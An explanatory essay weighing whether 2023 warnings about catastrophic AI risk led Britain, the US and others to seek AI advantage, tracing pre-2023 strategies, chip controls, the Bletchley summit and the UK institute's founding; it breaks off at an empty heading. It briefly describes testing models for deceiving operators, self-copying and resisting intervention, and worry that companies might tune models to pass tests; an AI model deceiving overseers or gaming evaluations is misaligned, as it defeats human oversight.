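# Did warnings about AI risk lead governments to pursue AI advantage?

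## The claim, and what would show it true or false

In 2023 scientists, company heads and campaigners told governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. That November the British and American governments each announced a public AI safety institute, which would test the newest models for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. By that summer officials in both countries talked about AI more as a source of growth than as a danger, and American officials talked of winning a race against China.

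Warnings about AI risk may have backfired by alerting governments to how powerful AI might become, which led them to pursue AI advantage, a lead over other states in building, owning or using AI for economic or military ends. The warnings came from AI safety advocates, a group of researchers, campaigners, funders and policy staff with no single shared programme. They still argue over whether courting governments was a mistake. Many other things could also have pushed governments the same way, and "led to" covers several different claims that need different evidence.

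### What the institutes were for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, so even its maker may not know everything it can do. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, either through misuse, such as building a biological weapon with a model's help, or through systems that escape human control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, named both dangers, though it attributed the fear of losing control to "some experts".

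Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. The developer gives testers access, and they set the model tasks and try to break its safeguards. Under the British plan, they would test whether a model made it meaningfully easier to carry out an attack. They would also look for signs that it could deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene. The institute would not certify any model as safe, and it took no responsibility for release decisions. It was not a regulator and could not compel anybody. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, the institute got to test models before release because the leading companies came to trust it.

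The American institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. Its tasks included helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* groups both institutes with a Japanese one and says all three had technical staff inside government, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, no regulatory powers, and a focus on evaluations. It also records that, before either institute changed its name, some analysts complained that such institutes might neglect national competitiveness and innovation.

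### Safety, security and the wish to be ahead

Engineers often separate safety from security by the direction of the harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) takes a simple version of this distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the system. A car that misjudges a bend because its sensors are poor has a safety problem. If it misjudges the bend because an intruder has rewritten its software, it has a security problem, though the resulting crash may be the same.

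Misuse of AI fits this scheme badly. A criminal can get a chatbot's help with a poison without anyone attacking the chatbot, yet the harm is deliberate. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts malicious use under safety, and that technical and policy people use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. An office that tests whether models can help with chemical weapons could honestly describe its work as safety or security.

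Advantage differs from safety as an aim because governments can't all achieve it at once. If all states improved their AI equally, none would have a lead. By contrast, people in Britain would be safer if all the world's leading models refused to help with biological weapons than if only British models did. Competitiveness, the ability of a country's firms to keep up with foreign rivals, falls between the two. A government can want its firms to use AI and earn more without minding that foreign firms do the same. It is seeking advantage once it wants to stay ahead or hold others back.

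One office may still do both kinds of work. The recast American institute's brief covered cyber, biological and chemical dangers and also foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The skills also overlap, since a hospital's defenders and a spy agency could both use a team's measurements of how well a model breaks into computer networks. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends this kind of monitoring to advocates partly because it also serves governments that care mainly about innovation or national security. To tell what an office's evaluations are for, one therefore has to know who receives the results and what they do with them.

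Securitisation, a term from the study of international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. For example, a government securitises floods when it stops treating them as a matter of drains and budgets, calls them a threat to the nation and sends in the army. In this theory the speaker has to persuade an audience, and can fail. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, treat talk of existential risk from AI as an attempt at securitisation. Even if the attempt succeeded, a frightened government might respond by restricting its own companies, seeking a treaty or trying to get the technology first.

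### Why a new name is weak evidence

"Introducing the AI Safety Institute", the British institute's 2023 founding paper, says that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It also says that the institute would deepen "the UK's stake in this strategically important technology" and enable wider adoption of AI in the country. Security and national interest were therefore among the institute's aims from the start, although its 2025 change of name to the AI Security Institute suggests that they were added then.

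Informed people read the American change in opposite ways, and the new name is consistent with both readings. Carvao (2025) said it marked a deeper change in national priorities, towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under another name.

Comparing official words across countries is harder still. Guo and Zhang measured which terms appeared near "safety" more often than chance in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The most strongly associated term was "health" in the European Union's texts, "robustness" in American texts, and "stability" in Chinese texts, where the word measured was *anquan*. *Anquan* means both safety and security, as Zhao explains, so the British renaming almost disappears in ordinary Chinese translation. Counting how often governments say "safety" would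 therefore compare different things.

Similar changes also don't prove a common cause. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) considers the two renamings alongside the changing titles of the international AI summits, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It finds that they all move away from testing for catastrophic risk as the main public theme, but says each shift has "an independent cause". Names are still evidence, because ministers choose them to tell the public and their own staff what they value. It is stronger evidence when an office drops a task or a team moves to another ministry.

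### Redirection, stimulus and displacement

On the redirection reading, the warnings won attention, staff and institutions, which governments later used to pursue advantage. Suppose warnings lead a government to hire fifty people to find out whether AI models can help make weapons. A later minister reassigns them to rate foreign models so that domestic firms can win contracts abroad. This counts as redirection because the warnings led to the hiring, but the government already wanted to outdo its rivals and the warnings did not increase that ambition.

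In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the harsher charge that some safety organisations helped bring about the shift themselves. They argue that AI companies and "AI safety" groups used claims of an arms race and of existential risk to speed up military use of AI, and loosened the meanings of established safety terms in the process. Their subject is how much risk a society should accept from military systems, so the charge is more about standards and vocabulary than about what happened to any one institute's staff. Where they argue that arms-race talk itself drove adoption, the charge overlaps with another reading of the claim.

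The stimulus reading is that the warnings themselves made states want AI advantage, or want it more. A warning that a technology could end civilisation also implies that it is extremely powerful. For example, a finance minister might hear a famous scientist predict machines cleverer than people, and decide that his country must own one before its neighbour does. He has no safety institute to redirect, and he may still worry about the danger as much as before. In this case, stimulus is true and both other readings are false.

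Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, describes a slower route to a similar end. By securitisation he means moving AI, and decisions about it, out of civilian and commercial hands and into the national-security world, rather than just talking about it differently. Influential people, including some safety advocates, predict that this will happen. Others then reshape their proposals to suit the security-minded politics they expect, money and policy follow, and the prediction comes true. Leicht thought this process was avoidable and was warning against it. His own evidence was that the United States had securitised AI only to a limited extent. Defence contracts for AI were small, and President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing, almost entirely in civilian terms. The essay gives a mechanism for stimulus, but also some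 reason to doubt that it had had much effect by then.

On the displacement reading, risk lost priority for other reasons, while an existing pursuit of advantage grew. Suppose a government falls over energy prices. Its successor closes the AI testing programme to save money and doubles a data-centre subsidy that predates all the warnings. No staff changed purpose, and nobody wanted the data centres because of a warning about extinction. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, gives this type of explanation for the change across several countries, citing the Trump administration's influence, rivalry with China, industry pressure and AI's growing commercial success.

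More than one reading can be true of the same country. If a new government with its own reasons for racing inherits a trained testing staff and uses it, both redirection and displacement are true. Stimulus and displacement compete more directly because they explain the same growth in ambition differently, so the question is how much of that growth would have happened without the warnings. An institute may also have changed its name but continued its old work, in which case there is no change for any of the readings to explain.

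### What to look for

Dates matter most for testing whether warnings stimulated governments to seek a lead in AI. If the warnings created that wish, it should be absent or faint before officials heard them. National AI strategies and military programmes from earlier years would rule this out and leave a weaker version, in which the warnings only sped up existing efforts. Evidence for the weaker version would have to include governments moving faster after the warnings, but the cause of any such change in 2023 is hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. By the end of May 2023, on Kraus's account, a prominent letter had called for a pause in training more capable systems and OpenAI's chief executive had warned of human extinction. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Google's management also declared a "code red" and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. A minister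 who became keen on AI that spring could have been reacting to the product, the money or the warnings.

Redirection requires that the institution existed before its new purpose, while displacement requires some other event, close to the turn, that could explain it in that country. Trump's return to office, for example, cannot explain France's opposition to European rules for general-purpose models. Kraus notes that France joined Germany and Italy in opposing them in late 2023, about a year before Trump won his second term.

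Redirection predicts that the same staff will use the same methods for a new aim, so its main test is continuity of people, money and tasks. Stimulus predicts new spending elsewhere, on computing, national models or weapons, and might leave the safety staff untouched. Under displacement, safety work should shrink or stall while older programmes grow in other departments. All three tests require knowing who did what at the start. When Britain set up its institute, a government taskforce gave the new institute its safety research and evaluations, but work to strengthen national AI capability stayed in the ministry, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Later growth in the ministry's capability work would not by itself count as redirection of the institute.

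The readings also differ on what we would expect officials to have said. Under stimulus, they would give the danger itself as the reason to lead, arguing that a rival must not be the first to have such a powerful technology. Under redirection, they would praise the institute's expertise and name a new use for it. Under displacement, they would talk about jobs, growth and needless regulation, and play down the danger or leave it out. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name "better reflects" what the institute already focused on (Kyle, 2025). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, attacking past "censorship and regulations". Such statements need discounting, because a minister who has staff and foreign partners to keep will stress continuity, while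 one who has just replaced a political opponent will stress the break. Any papers that officials wrote for one another before a decision would be better evidence than either announcement.

States that heard few warnings are the closest thing to a control group. If they pursued a lead in AI as eagerly as Britain and the United States did, the warnings look less necessary, which supports displacement. Redirection hardly applies to these states, because they had few safety institutions to redirect. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) reports a finding by the research organisation Takshashila that every major power chose innovation over safety. If that is right, it counts against any account that rests on the warnings alone. But it does not rule out stimulus, because a government with no safety campaign at home could have read the same open letters, or could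 have started racing because a rival had read them and started first. The best test cases are therefore states that set out to lead in AI well before 2023.

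## State interest in AI before 2023

Years before the public warnings of 2023, several governments had set out to lead in AI and published their reasons. Most of those reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk, although the British plan is a partial exception.

### China's plan of 2017

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The council aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

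The sums in the plan are targets for the size of the core AI industry, which the council wanted to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $145 billion at the exchange rate of autumn 2022) in 2030. The council named no total for state spending in the plan's chapter on resources. Officials were also to move AI quickly into military command decisions and defence equipment, and to make it easier for civilian and military laboratories to share their work.

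The council's reasons were that China needed a new source of growth and that "the world's major developed countries" were already treating AI as a way to strengthen their economies and security. It admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. An earlier Chinese plan, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (May 2016, translated by CSET), had presented AI mainly as a source of new economic momentum.

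The council said almost nothing about catastrophic risk. It worried about jobs, privacy, the law and international relations, and told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It did want AI to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. That phrase may refer to machines turning against people, but the council did not explain it or set a target for it.

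### American leadership, from an order to a commission

President Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2019. He claimed that the United States already led the world in AI and made it policy to "sustain and enhance" that position. He told research agencies to treat AI as a priority and budget whatever amount was appropriate, but gave them no new money. He also gave his national security adviser 120 days to deliver a plan, secret if necessary, for protecting the American advantage against "strategic competitors".

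The order also gave NIST, the standards agency that would later house the American safety institute, 180 days to plan how the government would help develop technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. The plan had to cover opportunities for the United States to lead in setting those standards. NIST was therefore part of the pursuit of American leadership more than four years before it had a safety institute. The dangers Trump named were attacks on AI systems, foreign acquisition of American technology, and harm to privacy and civil liberties, and he did not mention catastrophe.

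By then, Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 executives, academics and former officials. Its mandate, quoted in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The members unanimously approved the report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

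The commission's leaders were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip-making. They expected hundreds of billions more in the years that followed. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* proposed doubling non-defense research spending every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, and keeping American chips at least two generations ahead of China's. Congress was free to ignore these recommendations, but they show how much influential people already wanted the government to do.

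Much of the commission's case rested on China's plans. In a draft from January 2021, NSCAI cited the English translation of the 2017 plan as evidence that Beijing had goals, deadlines and resources for leading the world by 2030. China's State Council had likewise pointed to the strategies of developed countries. Officials on each side could therefore find a reason to hurry in the other side's publications, even without warnings that AI might end civilisation.

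The commissioners took some dangers seriously. They wanted governments to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, they feared that autonomous weapons could cause wars to escalate by accident, and they asked for biosecurity to become a top national-security priority. But AI systems escaping human control do not appear in the executive summary and are not the subject of any of the report's 16 chapters. The commission's argument for reliability was largely that military leaders would not use AI systems that failed unpredictably, and Congress would not pay for them. In his *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari compared the concerns he had heard to those that any technology raises.

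The commissioners treated most of the dangers they did describe as reasons to move faster on AI. They argued that human operators could not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks or drone swarms, so the United States needed AI to defend itself. Threats that have little to do with extinction can therefore lead a government to want more AI. This makes it harder to credit or blame AI safety advocates for the security turn, because defence officials reached the same conclusion independently, by thinking about other threats.

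### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The controls covered certain high-end chips, computers containing them, and some chipmaking equipment. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the chips had military applications.

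AI was part of the reasoning behind the 2022 US export controls. Advanced chips and supercomputers improve the processing and analysis of data, including through AI, and officials pointed to China's rapid progress in supercomputing, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The government was also concerned about support for nuclear weapons development, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. These were familiar concerns about a rival developing better weapons with the help of chips, not concerns that an AI system would help an amateur build a biological weapon or escape its makers' control.

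At a public briefing six days after the announcement, officials openly connected the controls to a September speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had called for the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies (Arnold & Porter, 2022). That goal was plainly AI advantage, and it went beyond the commission's target of two generations because it set no limit on the lead.

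OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. By then American ambition had grown from an unfunded order to a proposal for tens of billions of dollars, and then to an attempt to hold back a rival. Any effect of the 2023 warnings would have added to that growth. Public justifications don't fully reveal what advisers say in private, and someone may have supported the controls because they feared catastrophe. But that would not show that the controls depended on that fear.

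### Britain, where ambition and warning shared a document

Britain's Conservative government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. In the opening heading, it promised a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". It made a chiefly economic case, saying that AI would have a profound effect on businesses and that British universities and start-ups were already leading in building the tools.

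Of the five documents, only this one clearly mentions catastrophic risk. Ministers wrote that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's and whose aims differ from those of its makers. They asked the Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, to coordinate how departments assessed long-term safety. They also promised to work with the security services so that government would consider AI, including its more general forms, a top-level security issue.

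Some warnings had reached the British state before 2023, but the strategy does not show what effect they had. Ministers said Britain should become an AI superpower for the sake of growth and scientific strength, and they dealt with the long-term danger separately, through assessment and coordination. If fear of general AI had driven the ambition, they would probably have argued that Britain needed to build it before somebody else did. Still, the promise to involve the security services suggests that a government persuaded of the danger would hand part of the problem to people whose job is to protect the nation from its enemies.

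### Early fears of starting a race

Some people worried about catastrophic risk had long suspected that warning governments could backfire. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, described the problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which he revised until 2016. He thought that governments had a decent chance of building human-level AI first, and that hostility between them would tempt each to skimp on safety to win. International cooperation therefore looked like a good cause for donors. But a friend pointed out that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

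In response to the objection, Tomasik considered promoting cooperation without giving the reason for it. He also invoked the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each release a dangerous idea, and the one most optimistic about the consequences does so even if everyone else thinks it's a mistake. Cautious advocates therefore can't keep an idea secret on their own, even if they are the majority.

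He also reported a small piece of evidence from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors, with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Chalmers asked whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of such AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood the potential consequences.

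This account, written more than a decade before 2023, is very close to the stimulus reading. But it is one conversation, recalled in a footnote, with people who did not make national policy. The question was whether the government would stop AI, so the answer shows that soldiers who heard about the danger did not favour restraint, but not that hearing about it made them want the technology more.

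Tomasik concluded that publicity was "not too risky". He argued that films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar, so silence would protect little, and that governments could not design restrictions, or ways to verify them, for a technology they did not understand. He also thought that talk of an arms race made a more persuasive case for cooperation than vague appeals to goodwill. Finally, he argued that if governments considered the matter decades before strong AI became feasible, they would see that they had time to negotiate and would be less likely to panic. Most research was public at the time, he noted, so a country lost little by delaying. This argument about timing is the weakest of his arguments when applied to 2023, because ministers were hearing about the danger just as they saw millions of people using a commercial product.

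*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, appeared after China had published its plan. It argued that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict, even if no race was yet under way. The paper suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead. Its argument bears more on how advocates warned about AI than on whether they should have done so. An advocate can warn a minister that AI might help a terrorist make a virus and never mention China, but saying "we must win" carries the danger that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh described, whether or not the speaker cares about safety. By 2021 Schmidt and Work were using the language of winning with Congress.

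### Why many advocates kept away, and what changed

Advocates avoided governments partly for fear of starting a race, but many also doubted that governments could do much good. Tomasik quoted the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who had concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to develop. AI would be even harder to control if inspectors could not verify what laboratories were doing. Tomasik also suspected that technical research, of the kind done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was worth more than work on diplomacy.

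These reasons supported one another. If safety was a technical problem and there were decades left to solve it, attracting the attention of defence ministries had an obvious downside and a doubtful benefit. The passage on general AI in the British strategy suggests that the avoidance was never complete, but it was common enough for Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, to write a long essay against it in December 2022.

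In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Grace asked why people who thought AI might kill everyone had put so little effort into slowing it down. She challenged the assumption that nothing could stop a technology with large rewards, and pointed to cases such as human cloning, where societies had held back. She also questioned whether the arms race was the right model. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains security, but if advanced AI is likely to destroy whoever builds it, a state that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop.

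That argument can persuade only people who believe the technology will probably destroy its owner and who doubt that their own engineers can manage the danger. The West Point cadets, by contrast, thought Chinese AI would be far more dangerous to the United States than American AI. Grace's case for speaking out therefore depended on conveying a fairly specific belief, and official documents up to then contained little sign of it.

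Events had also weakened the case for silence. The Chinese plan and the American chip controls showed that governments already had the idea of an AI race, so silence could no longer keep it from them. Rapid progress in language models made it harder to believe that technical researchers had decades to work undisturbed. ChatGPT then brought AI to ministers' attention regardless of what advocates wanted, and advocates who stayed quiet would have left the discussion to companies and defence officials. People who changed their minds gave varied reasons, some of them years later, during a dispute over whether the change had been wise.

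### What remains of the stimulus reading

Before 2023, China and the United States had each declared that they aimed to lead the world in AI, for economic and military reasons, and Britain wanted to be an AI superpower. The warnings of 2023 therefore cannot be the origin of state interest in AI. Earlier warnings are an unlikely origin too, since the Chinese and American documents explain the ambition in detail without giving such warnings as a reason.

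The warnings may still have strengthened governments' existing wish to lead in AI, or changed what they wanted. Before 2023, officials mostly wrote about AI as a broad technology that would improve factories, hospitals and armies, and NSCAI called it a "field of fields". A country could lead in that sense by having many good firms and well-trained engineers. The risk warnings concerned frontier AI, a much narrower category that only a few companies could build. If the warnings had an effect, it may show in governments that already wanted to lead in AI and then began to want frontier models in particular, along with the computing power and the access needed to control them.

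## Britain in 2023: from a capability programme to a safety institute

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a large AI system with many uses, trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Over the following months Sunak heard and publicly repeated warnings that AI might cause human extinction, and in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Britain is therefore the strongest case of risk warnings getting a government's attention, and official papers record most of these events.

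### A programme for national capability

In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised to build "sovereign" national capabilities and make Britain globally competitive in a strategic technology. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. This was in addition to about £900 million for computing, including a new supercomputer. Sunak talked about growth, better-paid jobs and advances in healthcare and security. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned extinction, weapons or machines escaping human control.

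Donelan did say that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise it. She reasoned that the public and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it. A hospital won't buy a chatbot that it expects to make up drug doses, so even a minister who cares only about growth has reason to pay for reliability.

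Outsiders also saw a programme for growth. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described an effort to boost the country's sovereignty and competitiveness. Pieters (2023), in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, thought the main motive was to speed up the economy. Pieters was posting on a forum for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them worry about AI catastrophe, so readers there had good reason to notice a safety programme if ministers had announced one.

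Some later accounts omit this beginning. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* said of the British body that "its purpose has always been the same": to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. The April announcement contradicts that. It also shows that ministers wanted frontier models in particular before they had said anything in public about extinction. ChatGPT is a more likely cause of that ambition than warnings about extinction, since ministers named it as an example of what they wanted Britain to have.

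### From an open letter to the cabinet room

In March more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They warned that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could reliably control, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The taskforce announcement, about a month later, did not mention this concern. If the letter influenced the government, it did so slowly or through other people.

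The first visible change came on 24 May, when Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reported that this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged the existential danger. In the same joint statement, Sunak set out his ambition to advance British capability in AI, and the three executives agreed to work with the taskforce on it.

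TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives another account of the meeting, citing two people with knowledge of it. In this account, after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the executives by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The dates don't quite fit, because that declaration became public only the following week. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have confused separate conversations. Either way, the joint statement confirms that he and the executives discussed existential threats on 24 May.

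The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, coordinated the one-sentence declaration, which hundreds of scientists and industry leaders signed. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the signatories to nuclear scientists of the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison is awkward for advocates because the physicists' best-known warning, which Albert Einstein signed in 1939, helped persuade the American government to start work on an atomic bomb.

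In June, Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, said that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Sunak was more careful, saying before a meeting with President Biden that he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). Days later he told a London technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, according to UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be ‘geographical home of global AI safety’* (2023).

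In that speech Sunak also said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He took for granted that Britain wanted to lead, and made safety part of leading. Stimulus would predict the reverse argument, that AI is dangerous and Britain must therefore lead in it.

### What access to the models meant

At the conference Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. TIME reported that nobody had settled what that meant. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have let the government examine the models much more deeply than it could by chatting with them. The companies refused to hand over the weights, which were their most valuable property. They feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same.

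Officials dropped the request once they saw they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They still worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the testers would ask it about a harmless virus that takes similar skills to make.

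After hearing the warnings, the government sought more control over frontier models by requesting their weights. The request is compatible with a wish for advantage, since a state holding the weights could have used them for its own purposes as well as for testing. But TIME's account ties the request to testing, and officials dropped it once they no longer needed the weights for that. They would have had more reason to persist if they had wanted a national copy of the technology.

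### A critic of the race takes charge

The taskforce had been founded partly to make Britain competitive, but Sunak chose a chair who had publicly criticised the race to build AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written a yearly report on AI since 2018, took the post on 18 June. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI".

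Hogarth's essay may not be why he got the job. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* praised his commercial experience and connections and did not mention the essay. But it did describe the taskforce differently than before, saying that its key focus over the coming months would be safety research, in preparation for a global summit that Britain would host later that year. Hogarth called AI safety an under-resourced field and said that Sunak wanted to "supercharge" it. The announcement still mentioned growth and British capability in foundation models, but lower down.

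On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). They also named seven outside advisers. Two, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were researchers known for their concern about advanced AI. Three came from the security services or national-security posts, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce therefore had both safety advocates and security officials as advisers well before the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name.

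The same statement listed three jobs for the taskforce's staff: building safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. The last two had been part of the April programme, so the new name made the change of purpose look more complete than it was.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). In language like that of open letters from a few months earlier, the signatories accepted that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as quoted by the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade.

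The commitments made by countries at the summit were much weaker than their description of the danger. In a passage highlighted by Werd I/O's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, they affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which included testing. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous abilities, but the declaration did not require anyone to test a model or delay a release. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI.

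Sunak expected objections to inviting China and answered them in a speech at the Royal Society a week before the summit. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). If he had taken the warnings as a reason to beat China, he would hardly have asked it to help write the description of the danger.

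The discussion of AI's dangers included China, a rival power, but practical cooperation on testing went ahead without it, among Western and Asian partners. The second day produced a separate statement on testing, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the European Union and ten AI industry organisations behind it. China is not on the list, but its absence does not show whether it declined or was not invited. The participants recognised that governments should help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for abilities that threatened national security, safety or society.

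The countries at the summit also supported a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). This became Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak had modelled the idea on the international panel that assesses climate science. In *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, Perrigo (2023) judged that the summit had made limited but meaningful progress, but complained that there were few details about the access companies had promised.

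### The institute's instructions

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day. The government wrote in the founding paper that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its functions were to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

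The tests for loss of control might also cover whether a model could help build more powerful ones. Besides misuse and loss of control, the institute would examine social harms such as bias, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, Hogarth said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Fortune (2025) contrasted this claim with the social questions Sunak had given the institute, and the founding paper supports Fortune. The paper also defined AI security narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, and counted deliberate harm under AI safety, so most of the weapons and crime testing was safety work by its definitions.

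In her foreword to the paper, Donelan called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She meant that it had surprised everyone, and she went on to argue for understanding the risks. The phrase could easily have introduced a call for Britain to catch up instead, since the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had pushed the United States into the space race.

The institute's lack of regulatory power was deliberate. In his Royal Society speech, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His government would first learn what the models could do. The institute depended on the companies' goodwill for access to them, and TIME reported that officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them. Through the warnings,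 advocates had gained a place for their tests, but the institute could not stop companies from releasing their models.

### Where the capability work went

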